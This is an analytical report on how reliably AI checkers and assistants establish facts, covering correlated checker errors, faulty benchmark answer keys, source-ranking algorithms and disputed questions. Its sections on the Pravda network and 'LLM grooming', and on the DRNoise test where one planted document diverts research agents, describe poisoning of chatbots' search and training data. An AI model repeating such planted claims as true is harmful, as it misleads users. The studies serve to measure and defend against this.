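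Developers who add a second checker probably gain more by choosing a more accurate model than by choosing one from a different company, which is the approach many take. In tests that read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that using a different company's model lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example above, that would stop about one more false claim out of 60. The measured benefit was less certain, because it depended on how the verdicts were read. With one method, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within a family of models and 8.9% across families. With another, it was 8.4% within a family and 8.9% across families.

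Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a checker does when it compares a claim with a page. For k judges with an average error correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between the judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise this to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

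Kohli's test probably makes the models look worse than they are. "Wrong" meant differing from the majority of 100 people, and a third of the items were drawn from those people disagreed on most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But models also share errors on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

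*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. This is a bad sign for using one model to check another, though errors in the answer key could explain part of the overlap, because good models that agree on the correct answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

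Checkers seem to share fewer errors when they are given a source document. Perplexity's checker and GPT-6 Sol were both wrong on only 4% of the responses they compared with a source, and on 6% to 8% of those they checked without one. The overlap is low partly because one tends to miss errors and the other tends to raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues also raised accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6% by consulting a second small checker only on the fifth of responses about which Perplexity's was least confident.

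Researchers can prove that two checkers share errors even without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both statements, they have accepted the same falsehood. On three of the sets of claims, this method gave a lower bound of 2% to 11% for the share of jointly accepted claims that were false. The actual share was 8% to 37%.

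Such a test can't reveal most of the rest, because at least one of the models was consistent. If two checkers both accept 1987 for the Marley museum and reject the correct date, 1986, their verdicts show the same pattern as those of two checkers that are right, so someone has to get the right answer from another source to detect the error.

### Wrong answers in the key

Answer keys contain mistakes too, although OpenAI took some care over SimpleQA's. Two trainers had to reach the same answer independently, using pages from at least two websites. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The grading program marked 56 of these answers wrong. By hand, the researchers attributed 15 of the 56 to the grading program and 13 to the trainer. The other 28 revealed real faults in the test,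 so they put its error rate at about 3%. (Google mentioned such faults when it objected to the test of its AI Overviews.)

Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous and others had two right answers. One asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and reputable websites gave different dates. The audit could find a fault only if the third trainer's answer differed from the key. If all three trainers had relied on the same mistaken page, the key would have been wrong and the audit would have missed it. This may well have happened, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

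When Haas and colleagues built the cleaned version, they removed 145 of the 1,218 questions that had survived their earlier filters, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is four times OpenAI's estimate, partly because the earlier filters favoured questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly. Good models will always seem to get a question wrong if its answer key is faulty, so any test that keeps only the hardest questions risks collecting errors. Haas and colleagues also accepted a range of values for numerical answers, such as a city's longitude. Together these changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4.

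Reviewers have also found errors in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a re-examination that sorted the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, into verified, revised and uncertain. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced some benchmark errors to older tests from which developers had copied questions and answers without checking them.

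### What a high score can show

If 3% of an answer key is wrong, a model that is always right will score 97%. A model that scores 97% may therefore be perfect, or it may be right only 94% of the time, if it repeats every error in the key and makes as many of its own. A model could score 99% only by giving the same false answers as the key on at least 2% of the questions.

The problem is worse when errors are rare. In the 1,000-claim example, 12 of the 905 claims that passed the checker were false. A key that mislabels a random 3% of claims would mark about 27 of the true ones as false, so developers would count about 38 errors instead of 12. If they used this key to test a second checker, they would have trouble telling whether that checker had helped.

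Faulty labels can also change how checkers rank. Seo and colleagues found that 117 of 1,749 examples (6.7%) had wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among the models they compared, and the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

### Who is right when a model disagrees with the key

To find the bad labels, Seo and colleagues had four large models judge every example. When a model's verdict contradicted the label, other models reviewed its reasoning. The reasoning looked sound in 344 cases, and two people examined each of them.

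| Finding | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 34% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% |

The model was clearly wrong in only a fifth of these cases. But nearly half had no clear answer, and the two reviewers initially agreed only 52.4% of the time. The method also misses any wrong label that all four models agree with, so the corrected key may still overstate the accuracy of models that make the same mistakes.

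A strong model should not simply overrule the answer key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models had chosen the same answer against the key. GPT-5.4, searching authoritative sources, found the key wrong in only 23.8% of the cases it checked. Such agreement among models is a good reason to recheck a question, but it is weak evidence of the correct answer.

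Land and Bikel use a more informative signal. They flag questions on which stronger models agree with the answer key less often than weaker models do, because the opposite should happen if the key is right. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

Sometimes the model's answer and the answer key are both right, but the grading program marks the answer wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a review of 100 school mathematics problems that found about 30 to be faulty. Nearly all of the faults were in the grading, and only about one was a wrong answer in the key. Human corrections can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compares its own review of MMLU questions with an earlier one and reports a single difference, a right answer that an expert had accidentally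 changed to a wrong one.

### Counting the errors that survive

To test whether automated checkers can catch the remaining errors, researchers would need an answer key that doesn't depend on what the models have already read. They could build one from newly digitised archive records, such as old registers or local newspapers, and have two people confirm every entry against the original document. They could then write true and false claims about these records, give the checkers the documents, and count how many false claims remain undetected after one, two and three checks.

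If each extra checker catches most of the errors the previous ones missed, developers can make errors as rare as they are willing to pay for. If the number of missed errors levels off after the second checker, adding more of the same kind is a waste of money. Testing which of these happens would require thousands of false claims, because with only 60, the difference between missing 5 and missing 2 could easily be luck.

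A variation would show whether the shared errors come from the model or the documents. A second model would check one group of claims using the same documents as the first, and the first model would check another group using different documents. If changing the documents catches more errors than changing the model, developers should spend their money on finding independent sources.

Researchers would also have to repeat the test as assistants improve. Suppose a new assistant makes 20 false claims per 1,000 instead of 60, but the checker misses 60% of them instead of 20% because they are subtler. Twelve false claims per 1,000 then get past the checker, as many as before.

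## Whether good sources can be told from bad ones

Checking an answer against its source can't catch a mistake in the source. Using better sources would help, but a developer seems to need the right answers already to tell which sources are better. This is Chisholm's problem of the criterion again. Some computer scientists have tried to get around it by comparing the answers that many sites give to the same questions.

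### Ranking sites by how well they agree

Truth-discovery algorithms estimate which sites are accurate and which claims are true at the same time:

1. Give every site the same trust score, such as 0.8.
2. Score each claim by the trust scores of the sites that make it.
3. Rescore each site by averaging the scores of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores settle.

TruthFinder is one of twelve methods that *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares. It assumes that a claim is wrong only if every site that makes it is wrong, so

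confidence = 1 − (1 − t₁) × (1 − t₂) × … × (1 − tₖ)

where t₁ to tₖ are the trust scores of the k sites that make the claim. One site with a score of 0.8 gives a confidence of 0.8, and three such sites give 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

Suppose site A dates the opening of the Bob Marley Museum to 1986, site B dates it to 1987, and no other site mentions it. A and B also disagree about two other dates. Sites C and D agree with A on both of those.

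| | Confidence in its museum date | Confidence in each of its other dates | New trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 0.8 | 0.992 | 0.928 |
| Site B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the next round, 1986 has a confidence of 0.928 and 1987 still has 0.8, so the program has broken the tie without being given any correct dates.

This works only if the sites make their mistakes independently. If C and D copied their dates from A, the confidence in those dates should be 0.8 instead of 0.992, and A has no advantage over B. A program that doesn't detect the copying will give its highest scores to whichever site others copy most. Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying, because accurate sites would agree even without it, while two sites that give the same odd wrong date probably have a common origin.

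It is also hard to choose an algorithm for finding the truth. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues conclude that no single method suits every open setting. *From Appearance to Essence* found that testing the methods against only a few known answers gives biased comparisons, so choosing a method also requires many known answers.

### Google's attempt to score the web

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to tell good sources from bad ones, using 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, from more than two billion web pages. The programs misread pages more often than the pages were wrong. In one illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but five extraction programs of mixed quality report each answer 12 times. The method therefore estimates the reliability of each program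 separately from the accuracy of each site.

The researchers then checked 100 random websites with scores above 0.9 by hand, and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, as when a site about Hindi films mainly states that the films are in Hindi, and none failed for stating falsehoods. Fifteen popular gossip sites all scored in the bottom half, although 14 of them were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how well other pages link to a site.

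Google's method can rank sources without a list of true facts, but it worked much better with one. When Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database of facts, to set the starting scores instead of giving every site 0.8, the average squared error of the method's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the test also used Freebase to determine which facts counted as true.

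The method had two bigger limits. It could extract at least five facts from each of only 119 million pages, less than 6% of the total, though a current language model could probably extract far more. It also had no way to detect copying among billions of sources. By default, it sets each site's accuracy at 80% and the number of possible wrong answers at ten, so it would favor the 1987 date given by the Jamaica Observer and the museum's website over the 1986 date on the Gleaner's front page by 40 to 1. If one of the two sources for 1987 had copied the other, the odds should be even.

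### How a novice can choose between experts

A person who doesn't understand a subject faces the same problem when two experts on it disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers what a novice could use to choose between them: their arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and the opinions of other experts.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't tell whether the premises are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other can't, that may be a sign that the first knows more, but a quick and polished debater can look better informed than they are. A novice can more easily check whether an expert has an interest in the outcome. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

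Counting experts is the most tempting method, and Goldman shows when it fails. Suppose X asserts a claim and then Y agrees. Y's agreement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees, given that X asserts it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X asserts it and it is false)

If Y repeats 80% of X's claims, whether they are true or not, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. A thousand followers who repeat a guru's claims in this way add none either. If Y repeats 80% of X's true claims but only 20% of the false ones, Y's agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four. Y can add evidence even after learning of the claim from X, as long as Y would probably have caught a mistake. A newspaper that takes a date from a museum's website and checks it in an archive is better evidence for the date than fifty newspapers that just reprint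 it.

Goldman thinks that experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. If the same people keep making correct predictions, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that they know something. This answers the problem of the criterion only where questions later become easy to check, and a juror listening to two expert witnesses rarely has such a record to consult.

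### How models weigh conflicting pages

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models consider the source of a claim. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or product, and attributed each table to a different invented source. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

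They then printed the social media user's table twice. All 13 models switched to it, with an average shift of about 30 points, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When two different users made the claim in separate tables, the shift was 34 points. But when they printed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government. The models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of sources, and repeated text carries no weight in Goldman's analysis.

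Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training reduced the effect by up to 79% in one small model. Schuster and colleagues used fairly old models and made them choose an answer without reasoning first, so the newest assistants may do better.

Models also respond to features of a page that have little to do with its accuracy. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested models on real web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models much more than its style did, and including references had a neutral or even negative effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that most models, especially larger ones, favour particular news outlets, mainly left-leaning and centrist ones, when they select stories, and that prompting may not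 override this preference. These models in effect already use an unpublished list of trusted publishers.

### One false document

*DRNoise* (2026) tested research agents on 100 questions whose answers they had to piece together from records. For one question, the agent had to find the supplier that both held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the right supplier, but no document named it as the answer. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that named the wrong supplier, and changed nothing else.

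| | Right without the false document | Right with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

The last column covers only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the false document.

GPT-5.4 found at least one of the true records for every question. But with the false document present, it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records for only 16 questions instead of 45. It had little difficulty with the reasoning, and got 91% right when it was given all the records at once along with the false document.

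GPT-5.4 adopted the false answer less often when the source looked less authoritative. It did so 84% of the time when the answer came from a trade publication and 83% when it came from an official audit report, but 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its accuracy from 12% to 28% in one run. More specific instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64–67%, though the researchers wrote these knowing what the trap was.

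The test is harder than most everyday questions because the sources never state the right answer directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that did state it, GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document present rose to 63%, which is still a lot of errors for a single false document. None of the five models tested is among the strongest current ones, so the results may overstate the problem for those.

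### Planted pages and empty subjects

The best-known dispute over planted material concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites write nothing of their own. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes them as collecting material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation of a claim.

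NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from a Russian disinformation network, The Decoder reports. The chatbots repeated the network's stories in 33% of their answers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately feeding chatbots false claims.

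Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer another explanation. They think chatbots cite such sites mainly in "data voids", subjects on which reliable publishers have written little or nothing. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, according to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

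Later and larger studies mostly support them on false claims. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, collected nearly 90,000 responses from five models. Even on questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, less than 10% of the answers matched its version. However, when the Global Disinformation Index tested only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. Many of these answers added a warning, but about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's presented the claim as true.

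One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes without caveat, though its answer changed when the researchers repeated the question.

Citations follow a different pattern from false claims. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about the Latvian election from four assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. They appeared most often in answers on well-documented subjects, which the data-void account doesn't predict. The answers were still generally factual. Only 1% of the citations to these sources were to the Pravda network. Most were to overt state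 media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such. Ordinary retrieval in Russian seems to explain more of these citations than any covert campaign.

Only one page mentioned Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship, which made it a data void. Truth-discovery algorithms work by comparing sources, so they can't help much in such cases, and a site's good record on other subjects is weak evidence for a claim that only it makes. A cautious assistant would at least state that it had found only one source.

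Old pages cause a similar problem. A site that correctly gave last year's voting deadline has a good record even if it is now out of date, and ten such sites will outweigh the one that has been updated. Corrections don't always reach the assistants either. Full Fact found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about those claims.

AI-written pages make independence harder to judge. NewsGuard's count of AI-generated news sites passed 3,000 by March 2026, according to Sadeghi, who led its research on chatbots. If two such sites used the same model, they can share an error without copying each other, and a search for copied text would find nothing. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured text written by language models over other text. A website could therefore publish an assistant's false answer, and another assistant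 could then use it as a source.

### The case for a list

A developer can avoid much of this by having people choose the sources. They can examine publishers' records, as Wikipedia's editors do when they rate sources, and account for ownership and copying that an algorithm would miss. The models' unpublished preferences would also give way to a list that people can read and dispute.

Lists that only exclude bad sites sacrifice little coverage, but they may not achieve much. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to leave out of its searches. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13 out of 34), perhaps because other pages carried the same stories. Many assistants don't even apply official lists. The European Union has blocked the Russian outlets RT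 and Sputnik since 2022, but most chatbots still give users material from sanctioned outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

Limiting an assistant to a list of approved sites is much stricter. Suppose an assistant that can use the whole web answers 950 of 1,000 questions and gets 94% of those right, while one limited to a short list answers 600 and gets 98% of those right.

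| | Whole web | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 893 | 588 |
| False answers | 57 | 12 |
| No answer | 50 | 400 |

The list prevents 45 false answers and loses 305 right ones, so it is worth having only if a false answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

The lost answers come disproportionately from small specialist sites. Of the 85 sites that Google's researchers judged trustworthy, only 20 had a PageRank above 0.5, so a list of well-known sites would have left out most of them. A list also can't be used to settle the matter when two sites on it disagree, as the Gleaner and the Observer did over the Marley museum.

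### Testing rankings on answers that arrive later

Goldman's eclipse example suggests a way to test whether any of these methods works. Researchers could collect thousands of questions that are hard to check today but that anyone will be able to check within a year, such as the final cost of a bridge or the contents of a sealed archive. They would save each source's current answers and rank the sources in four ways: by agreement alone, by agreement with a starting set of known facts, by a curated list, and by a current model's own judgment. Once the correct answers were known, they could compare the four methods' error rates at the same coverage.

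If agreement between sources predicted reliability as well as a list of trusted sources did, a machine could rank sources without being told which to trust. If it did well only after researchers had removed copied pages by hand, developers should work on detecting copies. A test of this should report results for obscure subjects separately, because a method could do very well on average and still fail on subjects that only one site has written about.

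Testing the argument about planted pages requires a different experiment, in which an assistant answers the same questions with and without the Pravda sites in its search index. The difference would show how much the sites change its answers through search. GDI's comparison of 34 answers was a start, but detecting a difference as small as the one between 10 and 13 would take several hundred answers in each group. The effect of such sites on training is much harder to measure because it would require training the same model twice, with and without them.

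## Whether a machine can vouch for answers to disputed questions

A disputed question, such as whether a minimum wage increase was a mistake, may have no right answer, and better sources wouldn't supply one. Questions about what a bridge cost or when a museum opened differ because they have right answers even if nobody has found them yet. People ask assistants disputed questions anyway, so a fact source needs some way of handling them.

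### Seven kinds of grey area

People call a question disputed for several reasons, and the reason affects what a machine can reliably state.

| Source of the dispute | Example | What a system could state |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | "Crime is high in this town" | The crime rate, and how it compares with other towns |
| Missing evidence | The size of a crowd in the 1890s | The figures in the surviving reports |
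| Divided experts | When people first reached the Americas | The main estimates and the evidence for each |
| Forecasts | "Unemployment will rise next year" | A probability |
| Causal claims | "The new speed limit saved lives" | The number of deaths before and after, and estimates of the limit's effect |
| True but misleading statements | "Unemployment has fallen since the mayor took office" | That it had been falling for years before |
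| Value judgements | "The council was wrong to close the library" | What the closure saved, who lost by it, and people's reasons |

The statement about the mayor would pass any checker that only compares claims with evidence, because it is true. Stray (2025) argues more generally in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that truthful output isn't enough, since people can deceive one another using only true facts. To catch such deception, a system has to work out what readers will infer (here, that the mayor deserves the credit) and check that inference as well.

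### One claim about the minimum wage

A single sentence can combine several of these problems. Take "raising the minimum wage cost jobs and was a mistake", and imagine a state that raised its minimum from $12 to $15 an hour. Restaurants there employed 200,000 people before the rise and 198,000 a year later. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The 1% drop is a measurement. A machine could state it as fact and cite the statistics office, although the office might later revise the figure.

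"Cost jobs" goes further. It means that the state has fewer jobs than it would have had without the rise, and nobody can observe that number. Economists often estimate it by looking at a similar state that left its minimum wage alone. If restaurant jobs in neighbouring state A grew by 1% over the same year, the estimated effect is

−1% − 1% = −2%, or 4,000 jobs lost

If they use state B instead, where restaurant jobs fell by 2%, the estimate is

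−1% − (−2%) = +1%, or 2,000 jobs gained

Both calculations are correct. The dispute is about which neighbour better shows what would have happened without the rise. A machine could state both results as facts, along with what each comparison assumes. If it had a good reason to prefer state A, it could add that the rise probably led to fewer jobs. One such reason would be that restaurant jobs in state A had moved in step with the first state's for ten years, while state B's had not.

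Whether the wage rise was a mistake would remain open even if everyone accepted that it eliminated 4,000 jobs. Suppose each of those jobs paid $28,000 a year, and 150,000 other workers now earn $2,000 more. Workers would gain $300 million a year in total and lose $112 million. Someone who weighs every dollar equally would call the rise a success, while someone who gives a dollar lost by a newly unemployed worker more than about 2.7 times the weight of a dollar gained by an employed one would call it a mistake. A machine could report that threshold as a fact about these figures, and could add effects on prices and profits if it had them, but no measurement shows what the weight ought to be.

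### What agreement among fact-checkers proves

Many fact-checkers would give a sentence that contains several facts a single rating, such as "Half True". Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, object to this practice and to rating predictions before the predicted events have happened. In their view, both habits assume that facts are never open to interpretation and that a politician who contradicts the fact-checker must therefore be lying.

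Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, argued that critics of fact-checking had drawn examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly, and had offered anecdotes without counting how common the bad practices were. Amazeen's study found that fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, which would be surprising if their method were as arbitrary as the critics suggest.

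In his rejoinder *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that shared political bias could explain this consistency as easily as shared access to the truth. Uscinski also accused Amazeen of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about causes.

Two AI checkers that share their errors can agree on a wrong answer, just as fact-checkers who share a political bias can. How likely this is depends on which part of a claim they are checking. Political bias is a poor explanation for fact-checkers agreeing on a published employment figure, because anyone who doubts them can look it up. It is a much better explanation for their agreeing on a causal claim, because political preference can affect the choice between states A and B.

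A little evidence fits this division. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison of three American fact-checkers. They agreed about the existence of climate change but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only one had assessed the influence of racism.

### Why two studies of fact-checkers disagree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the "Half True" and "Mostly False" range. Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site best known for debunking rumours, and found only one real conflict in 749 matching claims. The two studies used different scales and different claims, so their results are not necessarily incompatible.

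The Fact Checker awards up to four "Pinocchios" for falsehood, while PolitiFact uses words. A preliminary version of Lim's study converted both to five steps:

| Step | PolitiFact | The Fact Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto Checkmark |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio |
| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios |
| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios |
| 5 | False or Pants on Fire | Four Pinocchios |

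It then merged steps 1 to 3 into one group and steps 4 and 5 into another, and reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings. Poynter (2017), the website of a journalism institute, found no statement that one organisation had rated true and the other false. Many of the supposedly opposite ratings were only one step apart, such as "Half True" and "Three Pinocchios". Merging can also hide disagreement, because "True" and "Two Pinocchios" are two steps apart but fall in the same group. Amazeen's earlier work had treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same, which makes agreement easier to reach.

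Lee and colleagues began with the original ratings, which matched for 521 of the 749 claims. They examined the other 228 by hand.

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra ratings, such as "Satire" and "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| One organisation checked before the evidence was in | 13 |
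| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The fact-checkers contradicted each other only once. The politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship, and the fact-checkers disagreed about whether "anyone" meant illegal immigrants or any American.

The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. One concerned a rumour that Congress had voted itself a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated this "False" and PolitiFact "Mostly False". Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because a spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. Uscinski and Butler could fairly call the decision to give partial credit a judgement rather than a fact. Counting all 59 as disagreements, and leaving out the 57 pairs that weren't about quite the same claim, gives 60 conflicts in 692 pairs, or about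 9%. That is still low. In the pay-rise case, a machine that reported the salaries and the office budgets without a rating would have contradicted neither organisation.

The choice of claims also affects how often fact-checkers agree. Lim's preliminary study covered presidential and vice-presidential candidates, and Lim notes that politicians can make a claim hard to check by wording it ambiguously. Lee and colleagues used every claim that both sites had checked, including viral rumours, which are often simply false. When most claims are false, fact-checkers will often agree by chance. Two people who each rated 85% of claims false at random would agree on about 75% of them (0.85² + 0.15²). But they would contradict each other on the other 25%, so chance can't explain why there was only one contradiction in 749 claims.

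Fact-checkers might agree partly because they copy each other. When PolitiFact rejected a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine, its article cited one that Snopes had published three days earlier. Both studies also provide little evidence about most fact-checks, because only about one statement in ten in Lim's study, and 6.4% of Snopes' claims in Lee and colleagues' study, had a counterpart at the other organisation. Fact-checkers may have avoided the same hard cases.

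### Readers who disagree about one passage

Ordinary readers disagree even when they have the same evidence. In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) turned real yes-or-no questions into 10,722 claims and asked people whether passages from Wikipedia supported them. One claim was that "it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation", and the passage concerned secret recording. Some readers decided that the passage refuted the claim, because recording openly is legal, while others thought it didn't settle the matter, because the claim doesn't mention secrecy.

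The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Among cases with five or more readers, agreement was 0.553 when no reader had marked the case as unclear and 0.206 when at least one had. The unclear cases made up about half of the whole collection.

Readers who reached different verdicts had often relied on different sentences. On a set of especially ambiguous cases, agreement about which sentences counted as evidence was 0.264 among all readers of a passage, but 0.565 among those who reached the same verdict. A checker that shows which sentence its verdict is based on would therefore help readers see why that verdict differs from theirs.

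Glockner and colleagues trained models to predict how human verdicts are distributed instead of predicting a single verdict. If three readers in five think a passage refutes a claim and two think it is inconclusive, the model should output 60% and 40%. These percentages describe how people read the passage, but they are not the probability that recording is illegal. The Illinois question has a definite answer once somebody specifies whether the recording is secret, so a useful assistant would answer for both secret and open recording.

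### What companies and governments ask for

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that the company reorganised the document around five values in October 2026. Two of them apply directly to disputed questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

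Honesty and human agency can conflict here. If state A is clearly the better comparison, honesty favours saying that the minimum-wage rise probably reduced employment, while a cautious reading of human agency favours leaving users to decide. An assistant can respect both by giving its conclusion with the reasons and the rival estimate. On the judgement "was a mistake", the Spec leans towards restraint. It warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

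OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* sets the goal of helping users explore several perspectives on political and cultural topics rather than offering a single answer. An earlier version of the Spec told models to assume an objective point of view and to supply important context. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* doubted that anyone could separate "important context" from controversy. The wage example supports this doubt, since including or omitting state B changes what a reader will conclude.

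In July 2025 President Trump issued an order requiring "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality" of the language models that US federal agencies buy. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* discusses the order alongside OpenAI's work on bias. The two requirements are compatible unless the evidence favours one party. In that case, a model that reports the evidence accurately will look partisan to the other party, and a buyer who judges neutrality by how pleased each side is would mark the model down for an accurate answer.

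### How companies test for bias

Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", as quoted by Fortune (2025). It measures this with pairs of prompts that approach one topic from opposite sides, such as a request for an essay defending a minimum-wage rise and another for an essay attacking it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses, and that Anthropic concedes "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

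The grading shows why a definition matters. Claude models did the main grading, and Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that puts about 500 questions to ChatGPT on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic. The test looks for behaviours such as expressing political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side. It leaves out web search, which is a large gap for anyone who wants a source of facts, because the choice of pages can slant an answer before the model starts writing.

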